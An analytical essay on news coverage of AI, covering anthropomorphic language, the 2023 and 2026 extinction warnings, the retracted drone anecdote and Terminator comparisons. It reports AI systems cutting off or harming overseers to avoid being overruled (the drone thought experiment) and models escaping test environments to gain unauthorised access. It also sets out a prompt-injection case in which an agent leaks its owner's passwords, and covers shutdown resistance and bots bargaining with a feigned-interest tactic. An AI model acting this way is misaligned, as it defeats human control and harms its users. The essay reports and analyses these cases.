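$$A=\log\frac{P_{\text{human}}}{P_{\text{non-human}}}$$

Suppose the human pronouns have a combined probability of 6% and the others 2%. The ratio is three, and its natural logarithm gives a score of about 1.1. A score of zero would mean both kinds of pronoun fit equally well, and a negative score would mean "it" fits better.

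Cheng and colleagues applied this to sentences about models, systems, algorithms and similar things, taken from about 600,000 research summaries and from the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news items that cited such research. The news items scored higher on average, both overall and in each of the ten largest research fields. This is the best evidence that journalists add anthropomorphism to what researchers give them. Scores rose over time in the research but not significantly in the news, so the study doesn't show that journalists were getting worse.

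The program measures a sentence's grammar more than the belief it expresses. It gave a high score to a sentence saying that large language models "don't actually think", which is a warning against anthropomorphism. A sentence about AI that can "mimic a human's cognitive" abilities scored low, apparently because it presents the AI as something a company makes rather than something that acts. Headlines favour short sentences with active verbs such as "beat" and "fool", so part of the gap may come from headline style in general. People also find the judgement hard. When two of the researchers labelled sentences by hand to check the program, they agreed only moderately until they had discussed their differences.

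### Tool or agent?

If an AI system as the subject of a sentence is a warning sign, the simplest remedy is to make a person the subject, as Aspen Digital recommends. Under its rubric for a 2026 journalism award, though, not every sentence needs a human subject, and writers may use human terms in an obvious simile or in scare quotes. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that an agent must act with forethought and intention and be able to reflect on what it is doing. Machines cannot currently do this, so Margaryan concludes that AI is a tool and that treating it as more shifts attention away from the people who design and control it.

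Margaryan was answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said on The Daily Show that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". Harari called AI an agent because he considered it the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself.

The two disagree less than it seems, because they mean different things by "agent". Harari is talking about what a system does without people directing it, while Margaryan defines an agent by what goes on inside it. The word "autonomous" causes the same confusion in news stories, because it can mean that a system acted without step-by-step instructions or suggest that it has a mind of its own.

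Reporters can check the first claim by asking for the prompt, a list of the programs the system could use, and a record of what it did and when a person stepped in. By this test, Facebook's bots did come up with their odd phrases without instructions, and the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture worked out its proof without a person supplying the steps. GPT-3's column fails this test because editors assembled it. Nobody had published enough about most Moltbook posts to tell whether they pass.

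No such record can settle the second claim, that the bots had "learnt to deceive". Lewis and colleagues wrote this because a bot would sometimes ask for an item that was worthless to it and later give it up as a concession. The transcripts show that the bots did this and that it could help them get a better deal, but not that a bot had any idea of what its partner believed. A careful reporter could describe the tactic in full without using the word "deceive", or attribute the word to the researchers.

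The advice to prefer human subjects needs a limit. Suppose an agent on Moltbook reads a post with hidden instructions and sends its owner's passwords to a stranger. "The owner used the agent to send out passwords" would be false, because the owner didn't intend that. "The agent sent the passwords after reading instructions that an attacker had planted" would be accurate. The agent is the subject because it took the action, and the attacker is still included.

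The security firm Wiz found that the people who ran Moltbook had left a database unprotected, exposing 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million of the keys that programs use to log in to online services. A headline about this failure should have those people as its subject, because writing that AI agents leaked secrets would blame the software for a human mistake.

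## Risk: the extinction warnings of 2023 and 2026

### One sentence, 350 signatures

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people. More than 350 people signed, including the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, also signed. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not (IT Brew, 2023).

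The statement included no probability, date or account of how AI might kill everyone. The headline on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but people had signed a statement about priority. Someone can want governments to give two dangers the same priority while thinking one is much less likely.

Many newspapers led with businesspeople, although the press release had led with scientists. Typical headlines were the New York Times' *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), though DW's first sentence listed researchers before executives. IT Brew compared the signatories to a who's who of the corporate leaders building the technology. The coverage was accurate, but it made the statement look more like a marketing exercise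 than it was. Among the signatories, Bengio was a university professor and Hinton had just left Google.

By the standards of 2019, the statement was a fair subject for a news story. Unlike the doomsday stories that quoted Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, it had the support of two of the most eminent researchers in the field. The signatures were good evidence that serious people were worried, but they did little to show that the worry was justified, and 350 signatures can't show what most researchers think. Katja Grace and colleagues published better evidence of that the following January, in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

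### The drone that killed nobody

In the same week, news sites reported that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. They took the story from the Royal Aeronautical Society's online summary of talks at a conference in London. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had said there that an AI-controlled drone was assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. The operator sometimes said no, so the drone killed the operator, he said. After more training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

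The reasoning behind the story is sound. Suppose a drone earns one point for each site it destroys, and the operator forbids four strikes out of ten. An obedient drone scores six, while a drone that can no longer receive orders scores ten, so it has an incentive to cut off its orders even if it hates no one. A penalty of 20 points for killing the operator would discourage that, but it wouldn't discourage destroying the tower that relays the orders. Similarly, Facebook's bots drifted out of English because their reward did not depend on using it.

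But no one had run the simulation. On 2 June the society added a note in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. PolitiFact also quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek, who told Insider that the service had conducted no such simulations. The War Zone, a military news site that had likened the anecdote to the *Terminator* films, added the correction to its article. Jalopnik acknowledged in *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* that it was among the outlets that had picked up the summary. By then, Stratton and Kehrt recall on the military news site The War Horse, social media was full of references to Skynet.

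Advice to avoid science fiction would not have prevented this mistake, because the reports would have been just as false without the Terminator. Advice to rely on people who work on AI might have made things worse, because Hamilton was in charge of testing AI. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces the claim to the society's report of his talk, so reporters had a named expert and a respectable publisher as sources.

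They had no record of the test. They could have asked the Air Force when it took place, which software it used, and why anyone would build a simulator in which a drone could bomb its own operator. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that. A story headlined "Officer warns of badly designed rewards" would have been true and useful.

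### Warnings from inside Anthropic

The 2026 warnings were more specific. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

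Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems act in accordance with human goals, replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, adding that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune.

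A month later, on 8 October, Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the companies developing the most advanced AI. His advice included no new evidence of how large the danger was. Hubinger, who had put the risk above 10%, was still working at Anthropic and thought the company was trying its best.

### What the reports left out

Readers needed to know what Hubinger's estimate was based on, whether other experts disagreed, and whether it applied to today's models or later ones. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times, addressed only the last question. It reported that Hubinger saw a "low" risk from current models and explained the terms "pretraining" and "superintelligence". But it gave no basis for the estimate and quoted no expert who thought it too high.

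The Associated Press left out the figure. It mentioned unnamed sceptics who suspected that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. That doubt about motive is a strange one to raise about a man who had just resigned, and it doesn't address his claim. The story also weakened Coxon's wording. It changed "the people building AI" to "some working on AI development", and killing everyone to a threat to human life. The first change was probably an improvement, since Coxon could not speak for everybody in the industry, but the second made his warning less clear.

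Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, made the clearest distinction between present and future models. The article, on the San Francisco news site SFist, quoted Hubinger's post in full and explained that he was worried about systems that could eventually improve themselves. Its headline dropped "more than" from his estimate, a minor omission. More seriously, its opening sentence gave the risk as 10% "without proper safeguards", a condition that was not in Hubinger's post. An unconditional estimate already allows for the chance that safeguards work, so Hubinger would presumably put the risk without them higher.

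Other outlets changed the meaning in their headlines or summaries. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) attributed the estimate properly, but Fox Business gave it the page title "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". The word "admits" implies a fact, but the estimate was an opinion. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios explainer, had a summary that referred to "Anthropic's warning", although the company had issued none. The picture above it showed an explosion. By comparison, CBS News kept both "more than" and the researcher in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

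Chivers (2026) reported in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. This was important news, but people might lose control of powerful AI systems without going extinct.

The Next Web came closest to explaining Hubinger's figure. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) described it as a personal estimate and said it was worth being precise about what such a probability means. Stanciuc also noted that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. Stanciuc was less careful in asserting that everyone involved appeared to believe the risk was real, since Coxon himself said that many people at OpenAI had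 not fully grasped the stakes.

The news did cover disagreement. A day later The Next Web ran *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), which described a dispute between researchers who supported the warning and the Pentagon, which rejected it. The dispute was real, but the Pentagon is a large buyer of AI and no substitute for a sceptical researcher, who would have been easy to find. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He complained that the media rarely separated what Coxon knew from what he was guessing. He also defended Coxon against false claims about his career, and thought Coxon was well placed to describe what people at the two companies believed.

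That distinction would have improved most of the coverage. Coxon had firsthand knowledge of his colleagues' fears, but he was one of thousands of researchers with a view on whether those fears were justified.

### What a personal 10% is worth

Gold (2026), a software engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that journalists mistake the "10%" they hear from Anthropic's alignment science lead for an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026) similarly argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the figure lends authority to a claim that no data support.

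They are right that Hubinger's number is not a measurement, but that doesn't mean he should have kept it to himself. Coxon's "could kill us all" is compatible with a chance of one in a million or one in two, while readers can tell from "more than 10%" how worried Hubinger is. People also estimate the chances of wars that have never happened, and some of those estimates are more reasonable than others.

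A reporter could have asked Hubinger to break the figure down. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone sees a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that it would not follow human goals, and a 40% chance that this would kill everyone. The overall risk is then

$$0.5\times 0.5\times 0.4=0.1$$

or 10%. Readers could see where they disagreed. Someone who expects superintelligence to take fifty years would reject the first number, and someone who thinks that people could switch off a misbehaving system would reject the third.

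Even critics of the figure got it wrong. Shendruk describes it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. That combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline, since Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be

$$1-0.9^{4.3/10}\approx 0.044$$

or about 4%. Hubinger may well think that the later years are more dangerous, in which case it would be lower still.

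### Panic or publicity?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes about what she calls the "AI panic", argues that stories about extinction distract readers from the harm AI already does. Rasmus Nielsen, a former director of the Reuters Institute, summarised her criticism in a Nieman Lab article, but contrasted it with studies that found most coverage was positive and led by industry. Those studies include the institute's own 2018 study of British outlets, which came well before ChatGPT.

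Later studies did find more talk of danger in news about AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles published on the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, attention to AI rose tenfold, and articles linked AI more closely with dangers and risks and relied more on experts and political leaders. The study's period ended at about the time of the extinction statement, so the statement can't have caused the change.

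Roe and Perkins (2023) studied 671 headlines from British news outlets between January and May of that year and found that warnings of impending danger were a major theme, alongside explanations and praise of AI. Neither study checked whether the warnings were reasonable, so an increase in them could reflect either panic or greater danger. Headlines are also a poor guide to their articles, as SFist and Fox Business showed in 2026.

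Weiss-Blatt and Nielsen can both be right. A newspaper may publish dozens of friendly product articles in a month and then put extinction on its front page for two days. The 2023 statement fits both descriptions, since many newspapers presented it as a frightening warning from industry leaders. The study of vendor-only stories that The Objective describes can't settle the matter, because it doesn't show how reporters treat employees who resign in alarm.

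Weiss-Blatt's claim about distraction is easier to test, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. In every case, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is strong evidence against the idea that reading about one danger reduces concern for another. The experiments don't address the complaint that covering extinction takes newsroom space and reporters' time away from present harms, such as biased hiring programs.

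Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, has taken up the problem of how to report stakes that are enormous but speculative. Proof of an extinction risk might arrive too late to be of use, so reporters can't solve the problem by waiting for it, but they can say plainly which parts of a warning are observations and which are forecasts. In September 2026 they had observations to report, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The Associated Press and SFist both included these disclosures. The incidents showed that current models could do serious damage, but not that later models would kill everyone.

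### Was the Terminator so far off?

Kurenkov's objection to science fiction suited 2019, when the robots that people compared to the Terminator were nothing like it. Some people who worry about AI also avoid the comparison for fear of sounding silly.

A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*, argues against denying the resemblance. In the films, Skynet is a military computer system that turns on humanity when its operators try to shut it down. Without the time travel and metal skeletons, the story is close to what many alignment researchers fear: a capable system that pursues its own goals and resists people who try to stop it. Someone who hears the warning and asks "like *Terminator*?" has understood much of it, and a flat "no" could persuade them that the risk is smaller than the speaker believes.

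Coxon made the same comparison in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), saying that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator* or other science fiction films. A reporter who strictly followed the 2019 advice would have had to leave out Coxon's own explanation of his fears.

The comparison still misleads in places. Skynet becomes self-aware, but the danger that researchers describe doesn't require self-awareness. The films also show a long war against robots that people can fight, while a superintelligent system might never need a robot or give anyone the chance to fight back. A picture of a red-eyed skeleton conveys only the misleading parts of the plot. A reporter who mentions the film should say which part is relevant, and a sentence about a system that resists being switched off is enough.

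Dismissing stories that sounded like science fiction helped readers in 2017, when the Facebook bots were harmless. It would also have led them to reject Hamilton's drone story, but for the wrong reason. The story was false because no simulation had been run, not because it resembled a film. By the summer of 2026 the same habit would have misled them. An AI escaping its test environment and breaking into another company's computers sounds at least as much like a film as a drone attacking its operator, but the companies that built the systems had confirmed that it happened.

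No study has measured how many people learned to ignore the extinction argument because journalists and researchers told them to stop thinking about the Terminator. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that readers can take extinction warnings seriously without neglecting other problems, so critics probably overestimated the need to protect them from the subject.
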